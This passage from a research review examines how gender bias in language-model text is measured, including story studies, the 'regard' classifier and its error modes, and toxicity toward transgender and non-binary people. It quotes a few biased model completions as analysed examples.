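In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (which also appeared as *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) looked at characters' positions instead. They wrote 50 scenarios about school, work and relationships, each in two versions. In the neutral version, neither character has power over the other, as when two romantic partners go on a date. The other version has a dominant character and a subordinate one, as when a doctor provides critical care for a patient. None of the prompts mentions gender or race, though all call the characters American. Five models from 2023 each wrote 1,000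 stories for each of the 100 prompts, 500,000 in total.

The researchers labelled gender using a version of ChatGPT 3.5 that they had trained on 150 hand-labelled examples to link names and gendered words to the right character. On a test set of 4,600 texts, its precision for gender was 98.0% and its recall 97.0%. They estimated race from first names, which is less certain because many names are common in several groups.

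"Laissez-Faire Harms" reports that readers from minoritised groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to see their identities in subordinate portrayals than in representative or empowering ones. These groups include women, but they also combine gender with race and sexual orientation. The figure therefore doesn't compare women with men, and it isn't evidence that models subordinate women hundreds of times more often than men.

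Ratios this large also depend on very small counts. If a model casts people from some group as the patient 300 times and as the doctor once, the ratio is 300, and one more doctor would halve it. It would still be clear that the model casts the group as patients far more often, but the exact ratio would mean little.

This is a better test of power than a word list, because the prompt determines which role is subordinate. However, all five models date from 2023, and counts from more recent models suggest that they now write most doctors as women. If so, women may also appear more often in the dominant role, at least in prompts about doctors. Running the same 100 prompts on a current model would test this.

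### Stories for daughters and sons

In their bedtime-story study, Muthukumarana and colleagues stated the gender of the child listening in each prompt but did not specify who the story should be about. They requested five stories for each combination of 16 models, 35 countries of family origin, 12 narrators (such as a mother, an uncle or a teacher) and two genders of child. After they removed refusals and failed outputs, 62,873 of the planned 67,200 stories remained.

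They counted words from published dictionaries. The last column of the table adjusts for model, country and narrator.

| Words expressing | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
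| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |

The stories were meant to be 100 to 200 words long. In a 150-word story, the difference in agency comes to 0.4 words, or about one extra agency word in every two or three stories for sons. A parent would not notice this in one story, but when the researchers pooled the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for every country and every narrator.

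The models produced the pattern in different ways. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons than for daughters but about as many agency words, while Gemma 3 12B used more agency words for sons and about as many communion words. Career words were more than twice as common for sons as for daughters, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them.

Three people then read 50 pairs of stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son, and judged which story put more emphasis on qualities such as agency and warmth. They agreed well with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored between 0.76 and 0.80 for agency, communion, ability and family. The word counts matched their judgments much less well:

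| Quality | Correlation between word counts and readers' judgments |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 |
| Agency | 0.25 |
| Family | 0.12 |
| Ability | 0.04 |

Only the correlation for communion was clearly above zero, so readers would probably recognise the 6.7% drop in communion words as less warmth. The 8.5% rise in agency words is a real difference in vocabulary, but it may not mean that the characters in sons' stories do more or decide more. Muthukumarana and colleagues likewise treat their main results as differences in language use. The three readers were all aged 18 to 25 and had engineering backgrounds, so other readers might judge the stories differently.

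The researchers also gave the 50 pairs and the same criteria to a language model they call GPT Astra-6. Its agreement with the readers was only 0.18 to 0.36 on a similar scale, so replacing human readers with a language model would not have solved the problem with the word counts.

The study does not establish why the stories differ. A model might write about boys for sons and girls for daughters, and describe boys and girls differently. Or it might change the story to suit the listener, whatever the main character's gender. Word counts that cover every character can't separate these explanations, but labelling the main characters and comparing only the stories about girls could. If those stories also had more agency words when the listener was a son, the listener's gender would have an effect apart from the main character's gender.

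### Other languages and other attributes

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of generated children's stories. According to Muthukumarana and colleagues, it documents gender and cultural differences in the main characters' attributes and in other story elements. Ouyang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to eight languages in *BIASEDTALES-ML*. They say the earlier collection suggests that stories about non-Western children emphasise traditional themes more often than modern ones.

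Ouyang and colleagues also write that Lucy and Bamman found female characters more often in "domestic settings and passive roles". This goes beyond what Lucy and Bamman measured. They found more family topics and lower power scores for female characters, but a family topic can appear in a story set anywhere. They collected only verbs whose subject was the character, so they did not measure how often other people acted on female characters.

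Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) ran the largest multilingual study, *StereoTales*. They generated about 650,000 stories of around 200 words with 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as gender, job or religion, and the model filled in the rest. Three language models then extracted 19 attributes from each story.

An arrow in the results runs from the attribute in the prompt to the attribute the model added. "Woman → administrative job" means that the prompt specified a woman and the model added the job. "Administrative job → woman" means that the model added the gender, so only this direction applies to prompts that don't specify gender. When the researchers pooled all languages, "woman → administrative job" appeared in three of the 23 models. When they analyzed each language separately, "administrative job → woman" appeared in all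 ten languages, though not in every model. The prompts that specified a gender also produced "non-binary → arts and creative industries" in all 23 models.

To count as an association, a link had to be statistically significant and have a lift of at least 2:

lift = P(attribute b, given attribute a) / P(attribute b)

This rule can hide stereotypes about women. Suppose 60% of a model's characters are women, and every administrative worker is a woman. The lift is 100 / 60 = 1.67, which is below the cutoff of 2, so the study would not record the link. If 40% of the characters were women, the lift would reach 2 when 80% of administrative workers were women. A model that writes mostly about women can therefore appear to have fewer stereotypes about women's jobs than a model that writes mostly about men.

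The researchers asked 247 people in the UK whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that the typical rater considered harmful, across all attributes, not just gender. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so a study in English alone would miss many of them.

*StereoTales* covers only part of what Lucy and Bamman meant by description. Its attributes include a character's job, education and income, but it does not compare the verbs and adjectives that the models used for women and men.

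### Which of Lucy and Bamman's findings recur

Models newer than GPT-3 still describe women and men differently when the prompt is identical and names no gender. This general finding recurs more clearly than any other.

The evidence on topics is patchier. Sports were still associated more with men in the biographies and personas that Mickel and colleagues studied. Family words were slightly less common in bedtime stories for sons, but those counts hardly matched the readers' judgments. None of these studies retested politics, war or crime, which are unlikely to come up in a librarian's biography or a bedtime story.

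Whether women are portrayed as less powerful than men may depend on the kind of text. The bedtime stories and the stories with dominant and subordinate roles both agree with Lucy and Bamman's finding that they are. But the words that mark women among GPT-4o-mini's software engineers, in lists that combine both kinds of prompt, include "leadership", "trailblazing" and "resilience". These women might well score as powerful on Lucy and Bamman's lexicon. The lists also include "barriers" and "imposter", so the portrayal of women differs from that in GPT-3's stories but is still gendered.

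Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz found that women scored higher than men on appearance in GPT-3.5 stories, as in GPT-3. The later studies did not repeat that measurement. The result could differ in personas, because in Llama 3.1's personas of software engineers, more appearance words mark men ("beard", "jeans", "hoodies" and "height") than women ("jewelry" and "curly").

Lucy and Bamman found no significant gender difference in intellect in their matched stories, and later evidence is mixed. Ability words were more common in stories for sons, but they were almost unrelated to how readers perceived the stories. In Llama 3.1's text about software engineers, "phd", "dissertation" and "scholarship" are associated with women, and "analytical" and "knowledge" with men.

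Lucy and Bamman also found that the gender gaps in GPT-3's stories were about as large as those in published novels. Mickel, Muthukumarana, Le Jeune and their colleagues did not compare their texts with human writing, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models exaggerate the gaps. Someone could test this by giving a current model the same opening sentences that Lucy and Bamman used and comparing its stories with their book excerpts.

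## Sheng and colleagues' measure of regard

Models can associate women and men with different topics, traits and jobs without making either look worse. To learn whether readers would think less of one group, researchers have to score how favourably each text portrays that group. Sheng and colleagues found that sentiment scores, the usual measure, failed to detect some plainly damaging sentences, and they proposed regard as a replacement.

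### Where sentiment goes wrong

Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. (XYZ stands for the person named in the prompt.) Programs like these mostly look for emotional words, and this sentence has none. It lowers a reader's opinion of XYZ only because readers know what a pimp does.

The emotion in a sentence may also be about someone else or an event. Sentiment and regard match in the first two of the paper's examples below and differ in the last two.

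| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard for XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | positive | positive |
| XYZ was a major bully. | negative | negative |
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | positive | negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | negative | positive |

"Happy" describes the friend, not the pimp. Dying alone is sad, but it doesn't make a kind man less admirable.

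The study's annotators received more detailed rules. They had to judge how a sentence would affect what "most people" think of the person described, whatever they thought themselves. Working as a doctor counts as positive, working as a waitress has no clear effect, and being an escort counts as negative. Being fired changes regard but being laid off doesn't, because people are usually fired for something they did. Being murdered by a neighbour has no effect, because it reveals nothing about the victim's character.

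These rules make regard a narrow measure. If a model described women as murder victims ten times as often as men, their regard scores could still be equal. "The woman worked as a babysitter", from the paper's title, would probably count as neutral, like the waitress, even though the job is stereotyped.

### The openings and the two models

Sheng and colleagues wrote ten openings, five for each of two contexts:

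- **Respect:** "XYZ was known for", "was described as", "was regarded as", "was thought of as" and "was well-known for".
- **Occupation:** "XYZ worked as", "had a job as", "had a part-time job as", "earned money by" and "started working as".

The researchers filled in the six groups to make 60 prompts. The small version of GPT-2 continued each prompt 100 times, and the researchers cut every continuation to at most one sentence. The final comparison used 500 texts for each group in each context.

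They ran the same comparison on LM_1B, a Google language model with an older design than GPT-2, trained on a collection called the One Billion Word Benchmark. The best-known examples in the paper, such as a woman who worked as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya", come from the medium-sized GPT-2, not from either of these models.

### How people labelled the sentences

The researchers needed human labels to train a program that could score thousands of texts. They first ran VADER, a rule-based sentiment program, on GPT-2's continuations. For each of the 60 prompts, they then randomly picked three continuations that VADER rated positive and three that it rated negative, which gave 360 sentences. They replaced the name of the group with XYZ, and three people labelled each sentence for both sentiment and regard.

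The labellers could choose positive, negative, no effect, partly positive and partly negative, disputed between large groups of people, or nonsense. To measure how well they agreed, Sheng and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of label pairs that agree, and P_e is the share that would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With all six options, kappa was 0.49 for regard and 0.50 for sentiment. With only the positive, neutral and negative labels, it rose to 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment. If chance agreement is about one third, a kappa of 0.67 means two people gave the same regard label about 78% of the time, which is reasonable for a question about what other people think.

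The researchers kept the 302 sentences that most labellers called positive, negative or neutral, and dropped the other 58. The labelling rules give two examples of "disputed" sentences, one about a woman who defends her policies aggressively and always gets her way, and one about a man who does whatever others tell him. Readers' attitudes to gender probably matter a great deal in such cases, but the measure leaves these sentences out.

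Sheng and colleagues replaced the name of the group with XYZ but kept the pronouns, as in "her friend" and "his kindness" in the table, so labellers could often tell whether XYZ was a woman or a man. If they judged the same behaviour more harshly in a woman, their labels would include that prejudice, and a program trained on the labels could learn it. Swapping the pronouns and asking new labellers to judge the text would show whether this happened.

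The other choice is using VADER to pick the sentences. This excluded any sentence that VADER rated neutral, like the one about 15 years as a pimp, so the training data lacks the cases that made regard seem necessary.

### How closely sentiment and regard agree

Sheng and colleagues compared the labels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the sentences in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

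| Comparison | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sentiment labels and human regard labels | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and human sentiment labels | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and human regard labels | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the respect context, people labeled sentiment and regard almost identically. An opening like "XYZ was described as" tends to be followed by adjectives about the person, so the tone of the sentence matches the opinion it gives of them. Sentences about jobs are more neutral in tone, but readers still respect some jobs more than others.

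The main evidence for a separate measure therefore comes from the occupation context. In the respect context, VADER's main weakness was misjudging sentiment. Its scores correlated less strongly with people's sentiment labels (0.78) than those labels did with regard (0.95), so a better sentiment program might have worked almost as well as a measure of regard. All of these correlations could be lower in ordinary GPT-2 text, because the sample had no sentences that VADER rated neutral.

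### A classifier tested on 30 sentences

Sheng and colleagues built their automatic scorer by adapting BERT, a Google language model often used to sort text into categories. They trained it on 212 of the labelled sentences, used 60 for development and kept 30 for the final test. They report a test accuracy of 79%, compared with 57% for VADER and 50% for TextBlob, another sentiment program. Always guessing the most common label in the test set would have been right 37% of the time.

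BERT clearly learned something useful from very little data, but 30 sentences can't pin down its accuracy. The approximate 95% interval is

0.79 ± 1.96 × √(0.79 × 0.21 / 30) = 0.79 ± 0.15

or about 64% to 94%. The 79% is an average over five training runs, but every run used the same 30 test sentences, so the averaging barely narrows this range.

For comparing women with men, the kind of errors matters more than their number. Suppose the classifier catches a share s of the truly negative sentences and wrongly calls a share f of the others negative. If the true negative share is p, the measured share is

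q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When s and f are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, true shares of 30% for women and 20% for men would be measured as 31% and 24%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how people evaluate language models, likewise notes that its own classifier's errors, if spread evenly across groups, weaken a difference and don't create one.

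Uneven errors can create a false gap between groups. Suppose that 20% of the sentences about each group are truly negative, but f is 0.1 for men and 0.2 for women. The measured shares are then 24% for men and 32% for women, an 8-point gap where none exists. The 30 test sentences came from six groups, or about five per group, far too few to tell whether the errors were even.

Even if the classifier made no mistakes, gaps of up to about 6 points could arise by chance with 500 texts per group and negative shares of around 30%. Sheng and colleagues show the shares only as bar charts, without margins of error, so the safest results to quote are the large gaps and the differences that recur in the same direction.

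### What the models wrote

The table shows which group in each pair received more negative text from GPT-2.

| Comparison | Respect context | Occupation context |
|---|---|---|
| "The woman" and "the man" | the man | the woman |
| "The Black person" and "the White person" | the Black person | the Black person |
| "The gay person" and "the straight person" | the gay person | the gay person |

Only the gender comparison changed direction between the two contexts. In both, the text was more negative about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people. Overall, LM_1B was less biased than GPT-2 across the three pairs.

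Replacing sentiment with regard widened the gaps in negative text. In the occupation context it also narrowed the gaps in positive text, because the regard classifier labeled more of those sentences neutral. Sheng and colleagues conclude that studies based on sentiment may underestimate bias. This is plausible for jobs, but uneven classifier errors could also widen the gaps.

The human labels can't settle this because the researchers chose equal numbers of VADER-positive and VADER-negative sentences for every prompt, which probably made the groups more alike in sentiment than they were in GPT-2's full output. The positive and negative shares should still be kept separate. In the labelled set, sentences about Black people were more often positive and more often negative than those about White people, which an average score could have hidden.

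### What follows about women

Because the gender result reversed between the two contexts, the study supports the claim that GPT-2 described women less favourably for openings about work, but not in general. Combining all ten openings would not give a fairer answer, because the two effects would partly cancel out and the total would depend on how many openings of each type the researchers happened to write.

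Even the result about work may come largely from one occupation. Sheng and colleagues mention in a footnote that "prostitute" appears frequently. If GPT-2 described 12% of the women and 2% of the men as sex workers, and otherwise described them alike, that would produce a gap of about 10 points in negative regard. This would be a serious stereotype, but a different one from belittling women in all kinds of work. Recalculating the shares without those sentences would show how much of the gap remains for other occupations.

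Regard would also miss much of the difference in jobs that Kirk and colleagues found in GPT-2. The most common job they found for women, waitress, counts as neutral under the labelling rules. If the model replaced every waitress with a babysitter or a receptionist, negative regard would probably not change.

The negative text about men may come partly from the openings themselves. "The man was described as" sounds like the start of a police report, and a model trained on web text might continue it that way. Two continuations in the researchers' follow-up paper fit this idea, one about a man "according to the complaint" and one about a woman "according to police". But they are weak evidence, because the researchers had added text to both prompts to make the result more negative. An easy test would be to use "my brother" and "my sister" in the same openings.

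### The 2020 follow-up

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, tested the small GPT-2 again with a newer classifier and 1,000 texts per group, and report the same trends. However, their main charts don't separate respect from occupation. This matters little for race and sexual orientation, where both contexts had shown bias in the same direction, but it weakens the confirmation for gender.

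The follow-up also tested the classifier against human judgment on a larger scale. The researchers took 100 texts for each of the six groups under four conditions, 2,400 in all. In three of the conditions, they put a string of odd words before the prompt, chosen to push regard up or down. Three people labelled each text. Their kappa was 0.40, or 0.53 counting only the positive, neutral and negative labels, so they agreed less than the labellers in 2019. About a fifth of all labels were "mixed" or "does not make sense".

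The researchers then averaged the regard scores for each group and condition. Across these 24 averages, the correlation between the classifier's scores and the human ones was 0.69. This is good evidence that the classifier can detect large shifts in regard, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the differences large with the added words. A gap of a few points between "woman" and "man" in ordinary text is harder to detect, and a correlation across all groups and conditions gives little evidence of whether the classifier can detect it.

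### Later versions of the classifier

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) released several versions of the measure and list the accuracy of each in *nlg-bias*, their public code repository. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Training data | Accuracy on the original 30 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the 2019 paper | 212 sentences | 79%, average of five runs |
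| regard1, majority vote of three classifiers | 212 sentences | 77% (23 of 30) |
| regard2, majority vote of three classifiers | the same data plus sentences labelled "other" | 80% (24 of 30) |
| December 2020, a single classifier | about 1,700 sentences | 87% (26 of 30) |

regard2 classified one more of these 30 sentences correctly than regard1. Its lead on the 60 development sentences was larger (92% against 85%), and the researchers recommended it as more robust. The December 2020 version is much better supported because it was trained on about eight times as much data, and it scored 84% on a new test set.

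More data did not make the training text much more varied. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, point out that the existing classifier learned only from sentences built on fixed openings, which makes it hard to use on ordinary text. A biography or bedtime story portrays its main character over many sentences, and the character may look foolish in one paragraph and brave in the next. The classifier's accuracy on single sentences that begin "XYZ worked as" doesn't carry over to such text.

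### An error in the official example

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, offers regard as a ready-made measurement. The classifier behind its tool, according to Hugging Face's *BERT Regard classification model*, is a single BERT model trained on 1,700 examples, which matches the December 2020 version. The worked example in Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Regard* happens to show how one mistake can create a gap between groups:

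- The first group has the sentences "xyz are described as mean" and "xyz are thought of as being too ambitious". The tool gives them negative scores of 0.02 and 0.97.
- The second group has one sentence about making too much noise and one about being "often violent". Their average negative score is 0.96.

The first group's average is 0.50, so the tool reports that its negative score is 0.46 lower than the second group's. Almost the whole gap comes from the tool's error on one word, "mean". Nearly everyone would take "described as mean" as an insult, and if the tool had given that sentence 0.97 as well, the groups would have differed by 0.01.

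With hundreds of sentences per group, one such mistake would have little effect, but a repeated mistake would matter if the misread word appeared more often in sentences about one gender. For example, if a model calls women "mean" more often than men, this classifier could miss the difference. Before trusting a gap, a researcher should read the sentences that contribute most to it and score each sentence again with its pronouns swapped.

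The training examples also contain "xyz" in place of a group. The classifier was therefore not trained on sentences like "The woman worked as a nurse", and if someone enters one unchanged, the word "woman" could affect the score. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, warn that such classifiers are prone to social biases themselves. They also object that such measures define harm only loosely, as unequal shares of labels.

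### Regard in current toolkits

Regard is still in use despite these problems. The AI Vulnerability Database, a community that collects information on AI risks, published its own copy of a version-two regard classifier, and Hugging Face lists about 5,400 downloads.

Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) call the regard prompts a "community standard" in *ROBBIE*, a set of bias tests from Meta. They included the 60 original prompts and made 214,460 more by inserting over 700 identity terms into the same openings. They tested five families of models, from GPT-2 to the first LLaMa, mostly in versions without alignment training, the later training that shapes how a model responds.

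For each group, they estimated the share of negative continuations with a 95% interval. Their summary score is the percentage of groups whose interval is not entirely below the average for all groups. Esiobu and colleagues call a score of zero ideal, but the six groups can't all be below their own average. If a model treated all six exactly alike, every interval would extend above the average and the score would be 100%.

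A lower score on the original prompts is therefore not evidence of a fairer model. LLaMa scored 67% with one set of sampling settings and 50% with another, a difference of one group out of six falling clearly below the average. The score doesn't show which group made the difference, so it can't show how the model treats women compared with men. The negative shares for "the woman" and "the man" would be more informative.

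Sampling settings can also change which group scores worse. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) tested how far results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 depended on the scoring program, the settings, the number of samples and the prompts. According to the summary in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022), changing the temperature could reverse the direction of the bias. A researcher who runs the regard prompts at one temperature should repeat at least part of the test at another.

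### Language models as labellers and judges

Current language models can interpret the word "pimp" and track whom a pronoun refers to across several paragraphs, so they avoid some of the old classifier's mistakes. Researchers use them for this work in two ways.

The first approach uses a large model to label training data for a small one. Udagawa and colleagues took up to 50,000 web sentences for each of 97 identity words and had the language model Mixtral label the regard for the group in each sentence. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 when every sentence counted equally and 0.82 when rare categories had the same weight as common ones.

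These scores are higher than the 79% from 2019 but aren't directly comparable, because they mainly measure how well the small classifier matches Mixtral's judgments. Two versions of Mixtral checked the labels in this test set, whereas the 2019 labels came from people. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral's judgments may be biased, and suggest collecting labels from a varied group of people or models.

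The second way is to ask a model to judge each text directly. In *Decoding Biases* (2024), GPT-4o scored other models' answers to male and female versions of the same prompt, and the researchers averaged the differences into a gap score. If those differences keep their sign, bias against women on some prompts can cancel out bias against men on others. GPT-4o also rated how biased each answer was, which isn't the same as regard. An unbiased answer that criticises a man's sexism could still leave a reader with a low opinion of him.

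A judge's reliability can be checked without human labels, at least in part. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used GPT-4o to look for gender differences in 19 categories of persuasive language, then repeated the analysis in two ways:

1. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the new results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the originals for messages and 0.81 for arguments.
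2. After the researchers replaced gendered words such as "woman" with neutral ones such as "human", the correlation with the original results was 0.99 for both.

The second check is more useful for regard because it tests whether a judge's score depends on the word "woman" rather than on what the text describes. It can still miss some biases, because a text about pregnancy suggests a woman even without the word, and a rank correlation would stay high if the judge exaggerated all the differences equally. Two judges that agree may also share a stereotype, since they were probably trained on similar text. Human labels for a few hundred sentences remain the best check on any of these methods.

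### Newer results for women and men

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) included the regard test in a comparison of methods for reducing bias in newer models, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5 27B. They based their main ranking of the methods on five other benchmarks.

An overall share of negative text can't show how a model treats women compared with men. If 10% of all continuations about women and men were negative, the share could be 10% for each group, or 15% for one and 5% for the other. The gap could also change direction between openings about work and openings about reputation, as it did for GPT-2. Anyone who runs the regard prompts on a newer model should therefore report the results for each group in each context.

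The closest recent evidence on women and men comes from a different task. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) compared models' responses to paired descriptions of a conflict, in which the person who acted was a man in one and a woman in the other. The responses were generally more critical of the man and more punitive in tone. Responses about the woman more often used empathetic or therapy-like language. These differences were larger and more consistent for conflicts in intimate relationships than for public ones. The overall pattern was similar when GPT-5.4 scored the responses.

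This resembles GPT-2's more negative text about men in the respect context, but the two results measure different things. When the model responds to a conflict, it evaluates what someone did, while in completing a regard prompt it makes up a person's job or reputation. It is also unclear whether the gentler responses show higher regard for women. Some readers might take them as kindness, and others as a sign that the model treats women as less responsible for their actions. Researchers could remove the gendered words from both versions and ask readers the regard question about "most people".

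## Text about transgender and non-binary people

Sheng and colleagues measured regard for women and men, but not for anyone transgender or non-binary. The claim that language models write more negatively about those groups therefore needs evidence of its own. (A transgender person's gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth. A non-binary person is not, or not only, a woman or a man.)

The evidence concerns two problems. A model may write hostile or intrusive text, or repeatedly use the wrong pronouns, when a prompt says that a character is transgender or non-binary. It may also never include such characters when the prompt leaves gender open.

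### Early tests of hostile text

In *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave five models sentences with a gap at the end, such as "The nonbinary dreams of being a ___". The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and BERTweet, which fill gaps in text and don't write stories. Their most likely words included "furry" for that sentence and "disability" for "The transgender is a ___".

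The researchers checked the top completions against a lexicon of hurtful words, which flagged 7% of them. They also ran the completed sentences through Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, which rated 13% as identity attacks, meaning negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity. Perspective flagged "The demisexual was hired as a joke", which the lexicon missed because the sentence contains no hurtful word.

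The 13% covers terms for sexual orientation as well as gender identity, so it is not a rate for transgender and non-binary people alone. The published percentages fit an average over all 47 identity terms on the list, including six such as "straight" and "cisgender" (not transgender). The wording of the prompts may also have encouraged hostility, because people who write "the transgender" or "the homosexual" as a noun are often unfriendly to the group, and a model trained on their text could continue in the same tone.

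*I'm fully who I am* (Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues, 2023) used more natural wording. Its dataset, TANGO, draws on sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, which is written by people in the community. In one of its two tests, small versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT continued openings of the form "[name] is [gender identity] and". The researchers used Perspective to score only the new text for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.5 as toxic.

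| Identity in the prompt | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Genderfluid | 16% |
| Genderqueer | 11% |
| Gender nonconforming | 9% |
| Woman | 4% |
| Transgender | 3% |
| Nonbinary | 3% |
| Agender | 2% |
| Gender neutral | 1% |
| Man | 0.5% |

The transgender and non-binary identities had a combined toxic text rate of 6%, compared with 2% for women and men together. The high combined rate comes from "genderfluid", "genderqueer" and "gender nonconforming". The rate for "transgender" was slightly lower than the rate for "woman". Every other identity had a higher rate than "man".

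Prompts that named a transgender or non-binary identity also produced 98.9% of the models' references to genitals. These prompts cover seven of the nine identities in the table, so an even spread would have given 78% if each identity had the same number of prompts. Such references are intrusive, which is a problem even when the text isn't rude enough to count as toxic.

The verb also affected the toxicity scores, which were usually lower when the opening said that someone "came out as" or "began to identify as" an identity than when it used "is". For transgender and non-binary identities, 16 of the 17 alternative wordings lowered the scores, but in all 17 the scores stayed higher than for women and men.

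### When the identity word raises the score

Ovalle and colleagues print GPT-Neo's continuation about Merlyn, who is genderqueer, as one example of toxic text. It says that Merlyn "has a history of being a lesbian", then repeats twice that she is a lesbian, but it doesn't insult anyone. Perspective probably rated it toxic because of the word "lesbian".

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. If a word such as "transgender" appears mostly in the abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse. It would then rate a language model's text about transgender people as more toxic, even if the model wrote equally kind text about everyone.

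The error can be large. In Nozza and colleagues' study, the highest rate of identity attacks was 87%, or 13 of 15 sentences, for BERT-large's text about "the demisexual" (someone who feels sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond). The researchers read the 13 sentences and found that four were positive or neutral, which would reduce the rate to 60%. Their lexicon had a similar flaw, because it listed "homosexual" as a hurtful word.

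Classifiers can also misjudge how members of a group write. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports this problem in language models used to detect harmful speech, so replacing an older classifier with a language model doesn't necessarily remove it.

The best simple check is to swap only the identity word and score each text again. The following average toxicity scores are invented.

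| Texts the model wrote about | Scored with "transgender" | Scored with "cisgender" |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Cisgender people | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Changing only the word raises the scores by 0.12. With the same word in both sets of texts, the gap is 0.03. A study without the swap would compare 0.30 with 0.15 and report a gap of 0.15, but four fifths of that apparent bias in the storyteller would come from the classifier.

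Another option is to hide the identity word, as Sheng and colleagues did with "XYZ". This can prevent text from being wrongly scored as insulting, but it can also hide real insults. Nozza and colleagues' study includes the completion "The transwoman dreams of being a man", which is hurtful because it describes a trans woman, so it becomes harmless when "transwoman" is hidden. Swapping the word has the same weakness. Scores may therefore be too high when the word is visible and too low when it is hidden or swapped.

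Human raters can tell these cases apart, especially if they belong to the group. The TANGO study sampled 20 texts about transgender people that Perspective had flagged, and authors who shared that gender identity judged 19 of them toxic. This suggests that the 3% rate for "transgender" isn't mainly a classifier error, although with only 20 texts, the true share of correct flags could be as low as about 75%. The sample included no texts about genderfluid or genderqueer people, so it doesn't validate the higher rates for those identities. It also included no unflagged texts, so it can't show how many toxic texts Perspective missed. A fuller check would give raters both flagged and unflagged texts without telling them which had been flagged.

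### Less hostility in newer models, but no uniform praise

Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, tested 14 models, from BERT to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1. They asked for one-word completions of sentences in three versions:

- "The neighbor was hired as a"
- "The cisgender neighbor was hired as a"
- "The nonbinary neighbor was hired as a"

The "cisgender" version controls for the effect of mentioning any gender identity, since people rarely mention that a neighbour is cisgender. Without it, the comparison couldn't separate that effect from the effect of being non-binary. The researchers used 3,100 sentences, with ten subjects, ten templates and 30 identity words. They hid the identity word before scoring toxicity and regard, and scored the sentiment of the new word alone.

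BERT and RoBERTa produced text with the least favourable sentiment, higher toxicity and more negative regard when the sentence contained a queer identity word. This pattern was weaker in models that generate text from left to right. The commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, tended to produce more harmful text when the prompt gave no identity.

Sentiment varied even between closely related models. GPT-4o's completions were least positive for queer identities, while GPT-4o mini was the only one of the 14 models whose completions were most positive for them. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash models, average sentiment was negative for plain subjects such as "the neighbor" and highest for identities such as "cisgender" and "straight". Developers may have trained these models to be careful whenever a prompt mentions identity, but the study didn't test that explanation.

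These results suggest that open hostility has decreased since BERT, but that praise for everyone has not replaced it. They are less informative about transgender and non-binary people, because half of the 20 queer identity words concern sexual or romantic orientation and the main averages combine all 20. A single word can also express only limited kindness or cruelty.

In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez asked GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 2 and 97 people how society views seven groups, which included women, men and non-binary people but not transgender people. They used a theory from social psychology that describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is. The models rated the groups more favourably overall, with averages between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while people's averages ranged from 2 to 4. However, the models ranked the groups in a similar order to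 people, especially for competence.

When people and models could choose their own words, they used more negative words for non-binary and bisexual people, such as "confused", "lost" and "indecisive". They also described minority groups as "brave", "courageous" and "resilient", which are compliments but imply a life of struggle. When the models generated longer text, their descriptions of non-binary and bisexual people were also more negative and focused on hardship. A sentiment score might rate a story about a brave survivor as positive and miss that the model rarely shows non-binary characters in everyday life.

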